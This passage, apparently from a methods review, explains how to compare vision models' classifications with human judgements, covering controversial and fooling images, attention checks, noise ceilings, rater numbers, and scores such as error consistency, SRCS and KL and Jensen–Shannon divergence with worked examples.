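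Their better evidence comes from a test without hand-picked labels. They used a gradient attack to turn random noise into pictures that AlexNet or ResNet-18 confidently labelled as objects. People saw three of these pictures and tried to pick the one that matched a given category. Overall, they did no better than chance, and no single picture scored significantly above chance. Zhou and Firestone's static pictures, which came from an evolutionary algorithm, had produced 29% agreement in a similar test with a chance rate of 12.5%. How well people agree with a network on fooling images therefore depends on how the images were made as well as on which answers are available.

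The two teams agree more than their conclusions suggest. Zhou and Firestone think it unlikely that their participants truly recognised most of the pictures. They suggest that people saw the fooling images the way someone can see that a cloud looks like a dog without taking it for one.

Reznik and colleagues avoid the problem of easy alternatives because each of their two labels is a robust model's confident answer. But the format also restricts the models to two labels. The researchers compare only the two candidate logits, so a non-targeted model that rated "toaster" highest of all 1,000 classes would still get credit for "lion" if it rated "lion" above "race car". A "neither" button would show how often people reject both labels, and a corresponding rule for the models would remove this credit.

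### Attention checks and exclusion rules

Some online participants click without looking, and their answers make an image appear more ambiguous than it is. If 5% of the answers to an obvious cat picture are random clicks among ten labels, the expected share for "cat" is 95.5%, even though everyone who looked saw a cat. Researchers use different rules to find such participants.

| Researchers | Check | Rule for exclusion | Excluded |
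|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson and colleagues | An obvious image every 20 trials | Less than 75% correct | 14 of 2,571 |
| Golan and colleagues | 12 choices between a sentence and a scrambled version of it | More than one error | 21, replaced by new participants |
| Zhou and Firestone (guessing among 48 labels) | Completion and response times | Incomplete data, or a median time below one second | 39 of 200 |
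| Reznik and colleagues | Five obvious photographs, 30 repeated images, response times, runs of identical answers | All four combined | 4 of 64 |

A good attention check has an answer that no attentive person would miss. Excluding people because they disagree with others about the ambiguous images would raise the measured agreement by removing the disagreement under study. Excluding people for answering repeated images inconsistently carries a milder version of this risk, since a careful person who is unsure may answer differently the second time. Reznik and colleagues excluded only four people, so the effect on their results can't be large. They also set their exclusion rule in pilot tests before collecting the main data, which kept them from adjusting it to suit the results. Zhou and Firestone confirmed that their findings held with everyone included.

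### The noise ceiling

Even careful people disagree, so no model can match every answer. If eight of ten raters call an image a cat and two call it a dog, a model that answers "cat" matches 80% of them, and no answer can do better. The noise ceiling estimates this limit for a whole set of images. Reznik and colleagues calculate two bounds for it, using the same method as Golan and colleagues:

$$L = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \mathbf 1\big[a_i = \mathrm{maj}(a_{-i})\big], \qquad U = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \mathbf 1\big[a_i = \mathrm{maj}(a)\big]$$

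Here $a_i$ is rater $i$'s answer, $\mathrm{maj}(a_{-i})$ is the majority answer of the other nine, and $\mathrm{maj}(a)$ is the majority answer of all ten. A tied majority counts as half a match.

To compute the lower bound $L$ for the image with eight "cat" answers and two "dog" answers, we leave out each person in turn and predict their answer from the majority of the other nine. The other nine are split 7 to 2 if the person left out said "cat", and 8 to 1 if that person said "dog". The majority is "cat" in both cases, so the prediction is right for eight of the ten people, and $L = 0.8$. The upper bound $U$ uses the majority of all ten answers, which is also "cat", so $U = 0.8$ as well.

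| Split among ten raters | Lower bound | Upper bound | Agreement between two of the raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9–1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 8–2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 7–3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| 6–4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 5–5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

With ten raters and two labels, the lower and upper bounds differ only when the raters split evenly. Leaving out any rater then gives a 5 to 4 majority to the label that rater did not choose, so every prediction for the lower bound is wrong. Over all 1,008 images, Reznik and colleagues' bounds were 85.9% and 88.1%. Each tied image adds half a match to the gap, so the raters must have split evenly on about 44 images.

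No model that gives one label per image can exceed the upper bound on these particular answers. As an estimate for new people, the upper bound is too high, because each person's answer counts toward the majority it is compared with. *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, which covers the same problem in comparing models with brain data, calls the upper bound overfitted. The lower bound avoids this by leaving the person out of the majority, but it tends to be too low, because the majority of the other nine people sometimes differs from the population's. If 60% of the population would call an image a cat, a model that answers "cat" will match 60% of new people. Over repeated samples of ten raters, the lower bound would average about 0.55 and the upper bound about 0.65.

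A model that falls clearly below the lower bound has missed something that people share. If a model reaches the ceiling, the data can't reveal any remaining fault, though answers from more people might. The ceiling applies only to the population sampled, which for Reznik and colleagues was native English speakers aged 18 to 50 in the United States.

Agreement between pairs of people is a lower standard than the noise ceiling. In Reznik and colleagues' data it averaged 81.3%, below both bounds, because a majority vote evens out individual quirks. A model could therefore agree with individual people more often than they agree with one another and still fall short of the noise ceiling. Evaluators should compare a model with the pairwise figure to test whether it would pass as another participant, and with the noise ceiling to test whether it predicts people as well as anything could.

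### How many raters an image needs

A label distribution from a few raters is only an estimate of the proportions in the population. If a share $p$ of the population would choose "cat" and $n$ people answer independently, the standard error of the observed share is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With ten raters and a true share of 0.8, this is $\sqrt{0.16/10} \approx 0.13$.

| Raters | Standard error at a true share of 0.8 |
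|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.13 |
| 51 (the CIFAR-10H average) | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.04 |

Ten raters are usually enough to find the majority label. If 80% of the population would choose one of two labels, ten raters will favour the other less than 1% of the time and tie about 3% of the time. They give a much less reliable estimate of how large the majority is. With a split of 8 to 2, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 0.49 to 0.94. Even a unanimous result is weak evidence that the whole population agrees, because ten raters will all say "cat" about 6% of the time when a quarter of the population would say "dog".

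This noise makes every model look further from people than it is. With ten raters and a true share of 0.8, a perfect model would differ from the observed share by about 0.10 on average. In the earlier example of three models and one image, the best model was 0.09 away from the human share, so ten raters couldn't have distinguished it from a perfect one. Distances can't be negative, so these errors don't cancel when averaged over many images. If the distances are squared, an evaluator can correct for this by subtracting $\hat p(1-\hat p)/(n-1)$ from each one before averaging, where $\hat p$ is the observed share and $n$ is the number of raters.

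Pavlovic and colleagues argue that fifty labels per image aren't strictly necessary, because soft labels from about six people per image were enough to improve their networks' match with human uncertainty. That holds for training, where errors in individual labels partly cancel over many images, but six answers are too few to measure precisely how people judge any one image.

With a fixed number of judgements, whether to use more raters per image or more images depends on the research question. Reznik and colleagues collected 10,080 judgements, enough for about 198 images with 51 raters each, as in CIFAR-10H. Using fewer images with more raters would have measured the label distributions better but covered fewer of the cases where models disagree. For an average over the whole set, images and participants both add uncertainty, and one unusual participant affects the results for 168 images.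 Reznik and colleagues therefore estimated their margins of error by resampling both participants and images 10,000 times.

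## Scoring agreement between model and human responses

Once people and a model have judged the same images, the evaluator scores how closely their answers agree. Some scores use only the chosen label, some use the order of preferences, and some use full probabilities.

### Binary agreement

To compute binary agreement, Reznik and colleagues give each trial (one person judging one image) a 1 if the model's label matches the person's and a 0 if it doesn't. They average these values over each person's trials and then over people:

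$$\mathrm{BA} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{1}{n_h}\sum_{i=1}^{n_h}\mathbf 1\big[\hat y_i^{(m)} = \hat y_i^{(h)}\big]$$

Here $H$ is the number of people, $n_h$ is the number of images that person $h$ judged, and $\hat y_i^{(m)}$ and $\hat y_i^{(h)}$ are the labels that the model and person $h$ chose for image $i$. With two possible labels, a model that guesses at random scores 0.5 on average.

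In the opening example, 90% of people called the attacked image a cat. Models A and B also answered "cat", so each has a binary agreement of 0.90, while model C has 0.10. The score reflects what people saw, but it doesn't distinguish A, which gave "cat" a probability of 0.51, from B, which gave it 0.99. Comparing each model with the majority label instead would give A and B a score of 1 and ignore the tenth of people who saw a dog.

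On ordinary photographs, a model can reach high binary agreement with people just by being accurate. If a person and a model each label 95% of a set correctly, and their mistakes are independent, they give the same correct label to about 90% of the images. To find out whether they have anything else in common, the evaluator has to subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

### Error consistency and copied responses

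Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed error consistency for this purpose in 2020. It records only whether each observer was right or wrong on each image, and applies Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad p_{\text{exp}} = a_h a_m + (1-a_h)(1-a_m)$$

The observed agreement $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which the person and the model are both right or both wrong. The expected agreement $p_{\text{exp}}$ is what this share would be if a person with accuracy $a_h$ and a model with accuracy $a_m$ made unrelated mistakes. A score of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means their failures are unrelated.

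Suppose a person and a model each get 80 out of 100 images right. They are both right on 70 and both wrong on 10, so $p_{\text{obs}} = 0.80$. If their mistakes were unrelated, the expected agreement would be $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, so the error consistency is $0.12/0.32 = 0.375$.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give this number a concrete meaning. Imagine that the model copies the person's result, right or wrong, on a share $c$ of the images. On the rest, it is right or wrong at random, at the same overall rate as the person. The two then agree on all the copied images and, by chance, on some of the others:

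$$p_{\text{obs}} = c + (1-c)\,p_{\text{exp}}$$

Substituting this into the formula for kappa gives $\kappa = c$. The model in the example is therefore as similar to the person as if it had copied 37.5% of the person's results.

This reading holds exactly only when the two accuracies are equal. Otherwise, Klein and colleagues show that kappa is the copied share multiplied by a factor that depends on the two accuracies. For right-or-wrong results, the factor simplifies to

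$$\kappa = c \cdot \frac{2a_h(1-a_h)}{a_h(1-a_m) + a_m(1-a_h)}$$

The factor equals 1 for every model if people get exactly half of the images right. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models of different accuracies on images that people find this difficult.

Error consistency ignores which wrong label each observer gives. If the picture shows a cat, a person who answers "dog" and a model that answers "truck" count as consistent because both are wrong. The score also needs a correct label, which controversial stimuli don't have. On an invalid adversarial image, where the attack has turned a horse into a dog, the score counts people's answer of "dog" as an error.

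### The bound when accuracies differ

Two observers can't fail on the same images if one of them fails far more often. The largest possible observed agreement is $1 - |a_h - a_m|$, which gives an upper limit on kappa:

$$\kappa_{\max} = \frac{1 - |a_h - a_m| - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose people are right on 95% of the images and a model is right on 60%. They can both be right on at most 60% of the images and both be wrong on at most 5%, so the observed agreement can't exceed 0.65. The expected agreement is $0.95 \times 0.60 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.59$. The highest possible error consistency is therefore $(0.65 - 0.59)/(1 - 0.59) \approx 0.15$.

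A model would reach this limit if it copied the person's responses on 63% of the images and got the rest wrong. Its score of 0.15 would be close to the score for unrelated responses, even though it copied the person on most of the images. The lowest possible score at these accuracies is about −0.10, so the full range is only about 0.25.

If people make no mistakes, error consistency is 0 for every model that makes any, whatever its accuracy. (If the model makes none either, the formula divides zero by zero.) This is a serious limitation for images that people find easy and models often get wrong, because those images expose the clearest disagreements. When Zimmerli and colleagues covered photographs with a half-transparent grid, people got 93.33% right and an ordinary ResNet-50 got 26.17%. With those accuracies, error consistency can't exceed about 0.05.

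One remedy, which Veli Safak proposed in 2020, is to rescale kappa between its lowest and highest possible values. Klein and colleagues prefer the multiplicative formula because its two parts, the copied share and the accuracy factor, each have a clear meaning. But the copied share depends on who is assumed to copy from whom. In the example above, a score of 0.15 could mean that the model copies 63% of the person's results or that the person copies 12.5% of the model's. Evaluators who report copied shares should therefore always assume that the model copies from people.

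### How precise published error consistencies are

Researchers had usually reported error consistency without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues estimate the margin with a bootstrap. They randomly draw as many images as the test set contains, with replacement, and recalculate kappa on that sample. They repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the kappa values as the confidence interval.

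They also simulated pairs of observers with a true error consistency of 0.5. With 400 images, the interval was still about 0.2 wide, about as large as the gap between people and machines that Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2021. Since the width shrinks with the square root of the number of images, 1,000 images would give an interval of about 0.13. Klein and colleagues suggest using at least 1,000 images, with accuracies near 75% and no higher than 90%. At 75%, the copying interpretation is only approximate (the factor is 0.83 for a model with 60% accuracy), but the task is less frustrating for participants than one they fail half the time.

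The estimates are also too low on average when there are few images and accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. In some resamples, one observer then gets every image right or every image wrong, and those resamples score 0.

Klein and colleagues applied the bootstrap to Model-vs-Human, the 2021 benchmark by Geirhos and colleagues. The benchmark compares 52 networks with people on 17 kinds of altered image, usually with four to six people per condition and 160 to 640 images. Its main finding held up: people's errors were more consistent with one another's than with any model's. Part of that gap arises because people have similar accuracies, which makes the upper limit on their error consistency with one another higher than the limit for most pairs of a person and a model.

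Most differences between individual models were not reliable, and each model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. The overall ranking was fairly stable, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.88 between the published ranking and rankings from 10,000 resamples. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. A tau of 0.88 therefore means a pair has a 94% chance of keeping its order, since $0.94 - 0.06 = 0.88$, although Klein and colleagues interpret it as an 88% chance.

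Klein and colleagues found a similar pattern in Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain and human behaviour. The top model for error consistency was a vision transformer trained with CLIP, a method that learns from pictures and their captions. It stayed in first place when they took the intervals around the scores into account, but any of the other models in the top ten could have been second. These intervals are rougher than those for Model-vs-Human because Brain-Score doesn't store the models' individual answers. The researchers had to simulate the answers with their copying formula, assuming that each model's unknown accuracy was in the middle of its possible range.

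Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is a cautious test of whether the models differ. Both models are tested on the same images, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and subtracting one from the other cancels some of the noise. An interval for the difference could therefore exclude zero even where the separate intervals overlap. Overlap between neighbouring models is a good reason not to trust small gaps in the ranking, but it doesn't show that the models are equally human-like.

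### Matching conditions by human difficulty

Error consistency also depends on how hard the pictures are, and the strength settings of different distortions aren't comparable. A blur of strength 5 and a noise level of 5 may differ greatly in how much they hinder people. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the Model-vs-Human data after putting all distortions on one scale based on human accuracy. For each distortion at each strength, they convert every participant's accuracy $a$ into log odds, $l = \ln(a/(1-a))$, and calculate

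$$\Delta = \frac{\bar l_{\text{distorted}} - \bar l_{\text{undistorted}}}{s_{\text{undistorted}}}$$

$\Delta$ is the change in average log odds divided by the standard deviation among participants on undistorted pictures. If accuracy falls from 95% to 80% and the standard deviation is 0.5, then $\Delta = (1.39 - 2.94)/0.5 \approx -3.1$.

Xu and colleagues used this score to sort the conditions into four groups: a reference group of undistorted and barely distorted pictures, a moderately difficult group, a very difficult group, and an extreme group in which people did no better than chance. They left the extreme group out of the model comparison because a model can't be expected to share errors that people make by guessing.

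Alongside error consistency, Xu and colleagues used misclassification agreement, which is how often two observers give the same label to images that both get wrong. The two scores can differ sharply. When the researchers reduced the contrast heavily, people largely agreed on which pictures they could recognise but gave different wrong answers to the rest. With one distortion that jumbles a picture's local structure, people failed on different pictures but often chose the same wrong label when they failed on the same one. The second result suggests that the distorted picture resembles a particular other object, and error consistency can't detect that resemblance.

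For each model, Xu and colleagues averaged the two scores and divided the result by the same average for pairs of people. Convolutional networks' errors were more human-like than vision transformers' on moderately difficult pictures, but less human-like on very difficult ones. Averaging over all difficulty levels would have hidden this reversal. One sentence in the paper's introduction mistakenly swaps the results for the two types of model. Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, ranked high at both difficulty levels.

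The matching equalises difficulty for people but not for models. On very difficult pictures with blur or one type of noise, the convolutional networks' error consistency fell almost to zero. A network that gets nearly every picture wrong would score close to zero even if its few successes were on the pictures people found easiest. Dividing by the score for pairs of people doesn't correct for this, since two people are usually about equally accurate. Some of the convolutional networks' fall in the ranking may therefore reflect low accuracy rather than a different pattern of errors. The averages also come from only four participants per condition.

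### Signed-rank cosine similarity

Unlike the scores described so far, signed-rank cosine similarity (SRCS) uses confidence. Golan and colleagues devised it to compare people's confidence ratings with the strength of a model's preferences between two options. They used it for pairs of sentences, and Reznik and colleagues adapted it to images with two candidate labels.

For each image, the evaluator calls one label positive and the other negative. A person's answer becomes a number from −3 to +3, where the sign gives the chosen label and the size gives the confidence (1 for "guessing", 2 for "hesitating" and 3 for "certain"). The model's answer is its preference strength, the logit of the positive label minus the logit of the negative one. The evaluator then ranks each person's answers by size, ignoring the signs, so that the weakest gets rank 1 and the strongest gets rank $n$. Tied answers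 share the average of their ranks. After restoring the signs, the evaluator does the same for the model and computes

$$\mathrm{SRCS} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar r_i^{(m)}\, \bar r_i^{(h)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} k^2}$$

where $\bar r_i^{(m)}$ and $\bar r_i^{(h)}$ are the signed ranks of the model's and the person's answers to image $i$. The score runs from −1 to 1. The evaluator calculates it for each person separately and averages over people.

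The table shows one person's answers on four trials and the preferences of two hypothetical models, F and G.

| Trial | Person's rating | Signed rank | Model F's preference | Signed rank | Model G's preference | Signed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +4 | +6.0 | +4 | +0.4 | +1 |
| 2 | −2 | −3 | −2.5 | −3 | −1.1 | −2 |
| 3 | +1 | +1.5 | −0.4 | −1 | −6.0 | −4 |
| 4 | +1 | +1.5 | −1.1 | −2 | −2.5 | −3 |

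Both models agree with the person on trials 1 and 2 and disagree on trials 3 and 4, so both have a binary agreement of 0.5. The denominator is $1 + 4 + 9 + 16 = 30$. For model F, the products of the ranks add up to $16 + 9 - 1.5 - 3 = 20.5$, which gives an SRCS of 0.68. For model G, they add up to $4 + 6 - 6 - 4.5 = -0.5$, which gives −0.02. F scores higher because its preferences are strong on the trials where the person was sure and weak on the trials it gets wrong, where the person was guessing. G has its strongest preferences on the trials it gets wrong.

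Golan and colleagues chose cosine similarity because the choice of positive label is arbitrary. If the evaluator swaps the labels on one trial, the signs of the model's and the human's responses both flip, so their product stays the same. An ordinary rank correlation measures each answer's distance from the average, so the swap could change it.

Even a perfect model would score slightly below 1 in this example. If it chose the person's label every time and ranked the trials in the same order, its signed ranks might be +4, −3, +2 and +1. The products would add up to 29.5, for an SRCS of 0.98. The person gave trials 3 and 4 the same rating, so no model can match the order of those two, but the denominator assumes four distinct ranks. Golan and colleagues chose this denominator because it gives the average score from breaking the ties at random many times.

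The loss grows with the number of ties. The highest possible score is about 0.97 for a person who judges 168 images and uses the three confidence levels equally often, but about 0.75 for someone who clicks "certain" every time. A raw SRCS therefore depends partly on how people use the buttons, and evaluators have to compare it with a noise ceiling computed from the same ratings.

SRCS also gives confident trials much more weight than hesitant ones. If a person and a model rank 168 trials in the same order, the top third accounts for about 70% of the score. This weighting is useful when low confidence means people were guessing, but it makes the score sensitive to a few images on which both the person and the model have strong preferences.

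### Scores based on label distributions

When many people judge each image, an evaluator can compare the model's probabilities directly with the label distribution. Peterson and colleagues use cross-entropy. For human shares $P_k$ and model probabilities $Q_k$,

$$H(P, Q) = -\sum_k P_k \ln Q_k$$

The score is low when the model gives high probability to the labels people choose often. A perfect match doesn't score zero, however, because people's own uncertainty, the entropy $H(P) = -\sum_k P_k \ln P_k$, remains. Subtracting it leaves the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Pang and colleagues used to define robust error:

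$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = H(P,Q) - H(P) = \sum_k P_k \ln\frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

Cross-entropy and this divergence rank models in the same order on a fixed set of human answers, because the entropy of those answers is the same for every model. Both are in nats when the logarithm is natural.

Model A gives "cat" a probability of 0.51, while 90% of people chose it. Its divergence from the human shares is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.51) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.49) \approx 0.35$ nats. The same calculation gives 0.14 for model B and 0.38 for model C.

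The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(P\|M) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(Q\|M)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence gives the same result whichever distribution comes first, and it can't exceed $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. The last row of the table shows how the scores would change if model B's probability for "cat" rose from 0.99 to 0.999.

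| Model | Probability of cat | Kullback–Leibler (nats) | Jensen–Shannon (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| B, more confident | 0.999 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

Both divergences place B closest to people and A slightly ahead of C. But lowering B's probability of "dog" by less than one percentage point makes its Kullback–Leibler divergence worse than A's. Because a tenth of people chose "dog", each tenfold cut in that probability adds about 0.23 nats, and the divergence is infinite at a probability of exactly zero. The Jensen–Shannon divergence barely changes as the probability falls, so it is the safer choice when a handful of very confident answers would otherwise dominate the average. Someone who regards odds of 999 to 1 as a serious error on an image people disagree about would prefer the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

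Peterson and colleagues' results show what a comparison with label distributions can add. They trained CIFAR-10 networks in several ways and measured cross-entropy against the reference labels and against people's label distributions. For a network of the VGG type, the results were:

| Training | Cross-entropy against reference labels | Cross-entropy against human label distributions |
|---|---|---|
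| Ordinary training | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Further training on reference labels | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Further training on blended images and labels (mixup) | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Further training on human label distributions | 0.21 | 0.34 |

The last three networks score nearly the same against the reference labels, but their scores against people's answers range from 0.54 to 0.34. The 0.34 includes the entropy of people's answers, so not all of it is error.

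Peterson and colleagues also use a simpler score, second-best accuracy, which is the share of images for which a model's second-ranked label is the one that people chose second most often. If people label a blurry picture "cat" most often and "dog" second most often, a model gets credit for ranking "dog" second. Training on human label distributions raised this score by about 5% on average, compared with about 1% for ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. Second-best accuracy doesn't measure how close the second choice came to the first. An image on which all 51 raters agree can't contribute because it has no second choice, and with only two labels the score adds nothing to ordinary accuracy.

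### What distorts each score

Temperature scaling is an easy way to change a model's general level of confidence without altering any of its decisions. The evaluator divides all the model's logits by a constant $T$ before applying softmax. Values above 1 make the probabilities more moderate, and values below 1 make them more extreme. Model B's logit difference is 4.60, and dividing it by 2.09 gives 2.20, the log odds of the human share, so B's divergence on this image falls to zero. The right value of $T$ would do the same for model A. No value would do it for model C, because dividing by a positive number never changes which label has the higher logit.

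Evaluators who compare probabilities should therefore report the divergence both before and after temperature scaling, using a single $T$ for all images, fitted on a separate set. The drop in divergence shows how much of the disagreement came from the model being generally overconfident or underconfident. The remaining divergence comes from individual images on which the model is too confident, not confident enough, or wrong.

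Binary agreement, error consistency, SRCS and second-best accuracy don't change with temperature, because scaling preserves the order of the labels and the order of a two-label model's preferences, so they can't detect overconfidence. If model F's preferences were a hundred times weaker, at +0.060, −0.025, −0.004 and −0.011, its SRCS would still be 0.68, although the model would be nearly indifferent on every image. On a single image, SRCS can only be 1 or −1, so it can't distinguish A from B.

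Using a small number of raters biases Kullback–Leibler divergence upward but does not bias cross-entropy. Suppose 90% of the population would call an image a cat, and a model gives "cat" a probability of exactly 0.90. The true divergence is zero, but the model's divergence from the observed shares will average about 0.06 nats with ten raters and about 0.01 with 51. This bias comes from the entropy term, since a small group of raters is more unanimous on average than the population. Cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the human shares, so errors above and below the true share cancel over many images. Differences in divergence between two models on the same images are also unbiased because the entropy term drops out, so only the absolute divergence from people is overestimated.

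The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence also matters. If all ten raters say "cat", the observed share for "dog" is zero, and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is infinite for any model that gives "dog" a positive probability. Putting the human distribution first avoids this. Second-best accuracy is even more fragile, because when nine of ten raters agree, one careless click can determine people's second choice.

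Restricting people to two labels causes a different problem, because the evaluator then has to rescale the model's probabilities for those labels to add up to 1. A model that gave "lion" 0.04 and "race car" 0.02 would appear to favour the lion by 0.67 to 0.33.

| Score | Human data it needs | Does the model's general confidence affect it? | Main source of distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary agreement | One label per person | No | High accuracy on easy images raises it |
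| Error consistency | One label per person, and a correct label | No | Different accuracies limit it |
| SRCS | A choice between two labels with a confidence rating | No | Tied ratings lower it |
| Cross-entropy | Many labels per image | Yes | Includes people's own uncertainty |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Many labels per image | Yes | Few raters inflate it, and near-zero probabilities dominate it |
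| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Many labels per image | Yes | Few raters inflate it |
| Second-best accuracy | Many labels per image and more than two options | No | A single answer can decide people's second choice |

### Choosing a score

Controversial stimuli have two candidate labels and no correct one, so error consistency doesn't suit them, but binary agreement and SRCS do. Both are worth reporting, because binary agreement is easy to interpret and SRCS shows whether the disagreements fall on images that draw strong responses from people and the model.

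Error consistency is a reasonable measure for distorted photographs with reliable labels if people and models have similar accuracies. The evaluator should report both accuracies and the highest error consistency possible at those accuracies, and add misclassification agreement to show whether people and models give the same wrong answers. When people make almost no mistakes, error consistency is uninformative, and it is better to report the difference in accuracy.

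Testing whether a model is as uncertain as people requires label distributions, preferably from around fifty raters per image, as in CIFAR-10H. Cross-entropy is then best for ranking models, and Kullback–Leibler divergence, corrected for the number of raters, is better for measuring how far a model is from people. SRCS can't compare uncertainty because it discards the absolute strength of every preference.

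### Resampling people and images

Any agreement score would vary with the people and images sampled. Klein and colleagues' bootstrap resamples only images, so its intervals show how the score might vary with new images judged by the same few people, but omit variation from recruiting different people.

Reznik and colleagues resample both participants and images. They draw 60 participants with replacement from the 60 in the study. They also draw images with replacement, separately within each of the six groups of 168 images made for a particular pair of models, so that every resample contains the same number from each pair. They weight each answer by the number of times its participant was drawn multiplied by the number of times its image was drawn. They then recalculate the scores and the noise ceiling, repeat the process 10,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

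They use the same resamples for every model, so they can test differences between models directly. Suppose two models have binary agreements of 67% and 70%, each with an interval of about four points on either side. The intervals overlap widely, but if the second model has higher agreement in 99% of the resamples, the difference is probably real, because each resample compares both models on the same people and images.

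Resampling people and images together counts the noise in individual answers more than once, so the intervals tend to be somewhat too wide. This makes the method conservative, but it can also hide small differences. The number of resamples also limits how small the p-values can be. With 10,000 resamples, the smallest two-sided p-value is about 0.0002, however large the effect.

Golan and colleagues divided 100 participants into ten groups of ten and gave each group its own set of sentence pairs, so each group was a small replication with new people and new material. They chose this design so that they could test whether one model consistently beat another across the groups without a bootstrap. They used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the ten differences between the models by size and compares the positive ones with the negative ones. This is simpler than resampling, but with only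 ten groups, the two-sided p-value can't fall below $2/2^{10} \approx 0.002$.

Comparing many models also risks false findings. Seventeen models form 136 pairs, and even if no models really differed, about seven pairs would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Both papers therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which tightens the threshold to keep the expected share of false findings among the reported differences below 5%.

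## When graded scores show what binary scores miss

The experiment by Reznik and colleagues allows a direct comparison of binary agreement and SRCS, because both scores use the same answers from the same 60 people. Each of the four targeted models agreed with people on about half of the trials, which is what guessing would produce. SRCS, which also takes confidence into account, showed a weak link between people and two of the models.

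### Results on the targeted images

The table gives each model's results on the 504 images made for it and an opponent. The p-values are for the difference between SRCS and zero and are adjusted for the number of models tested.

| Model | Binary agreement (95% interval) | SRCS | Adjusted p-value for SRCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% (47.3–55.3) | 0.102 | 0.018 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% (46.7–54.8) | 0.148 | 0.0008 |
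| Swin-L | 49.3% (45.3–53.3) | 0.074 | 0.070 |
| ViT-B | 48.6% (44.5–52.4) | 0.021 | 0.625 |

None of the binary agreement scores differs reliably from 50%. People's answers were consistent enough to allow much higher agreement, since the lower bounds of the noise ceiling were 85.0% to 86.8%. SRCS is reliably above zero for the two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, but not for the two transformers.

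### Why binary agreement had to average 50%

The two models targeted by each image prefer opposite labels, so every answer agrees with exactly one of them. The four binary agreement rates therefore had to average 50%, and the published figures (51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6%) do.

SRCS doesn't have this restriction. Take two opposing models, $m$ and $m'$, and one person who judges $n$ of their images. Let $h_i$ be the rank of the person's confidence on image $i$, and let $r_i$ and $r'_i$ be the ranks of the two models' preference strengths. If $s_i$ is 1 when the person sides with $m$ and −1 when the person sides with $m'$, the two scores add up to

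$$\mathrm{SRCS}_m + \mathrm{SRCS}_{m'} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,h_i\,(r_i - r'_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} k^2}$$

Binary agreement in effect sets every rank to 1, so every bracketed term is zero and the two models' results cancel. With real ranks, the sum is positive if people tend to agree with whichever model has the higher-ranked preference.

In the next table, a person judges four images made for two hypothetical models, H and K. The person is certain every time, so the four ratings tie and each gets a rank of 2.5.

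| Image | Person sides with | Rank of H's preference | Rank of K's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | H | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | K | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | K | 1 | 4 |

Both models have a binary agreement of 50%. Model H's SRCS is $2.5 \times (4 + 3 - 2 - 1)/30 \approx 0.33$, and model K's is the same. Each model is right when its preference is strong and wrong when it is weak. Someone who knew both models' preference strengths could predict all four of the person's answers instead of guessing, which is the best they could do with only the labels.

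The four published SRCS values average 0.086, so the real models show a weak version of this pattern. To estimate its size roughly for ConvNeXt-L, suppose people's confidence is unrelated to whether they agree with the model, and agreement rises steadily from the model's weakest preference to its strongest. An SRCS of 0.148 would then mean that ConvNeXt-L agreed with people on about 64% of trials in the stronger half of its preferences and about 37% in the weaker half, a difference that can't be seen in the average of 50.8%.

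Part of the link may come from how the images were made. The search was designed to raise both models' confidence, but it didn't always raise them equally. If a picture looks mostly like a lion, the search may have produced only a slight preference for "race car" in one model while the other strongly favoured "lion". People would then agree with the more confident model. To see how much of the link depends on such images, an evaluator could recalculate SRCS using only images where both models had strong preferences.

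### What the simulation adds

The four agreements must average 50%, but each one could have been far from it. In the simulation by Reznik and colleagues, the model whose preferences guided the simulated people agreed with them on 85.5% to 87.9% of trials, so the other three models had to average about 38%.

At most one of the four models could have matched people's preferences on the kinds of image the search can reach. If two models had both done so, they couldn't have confidently given the same image different labels, and the search would have found no strongly controversial images for that pair. It found such images for every pair. The highest actual score was 51.3%, so none of the models matched people's preferences on these images.

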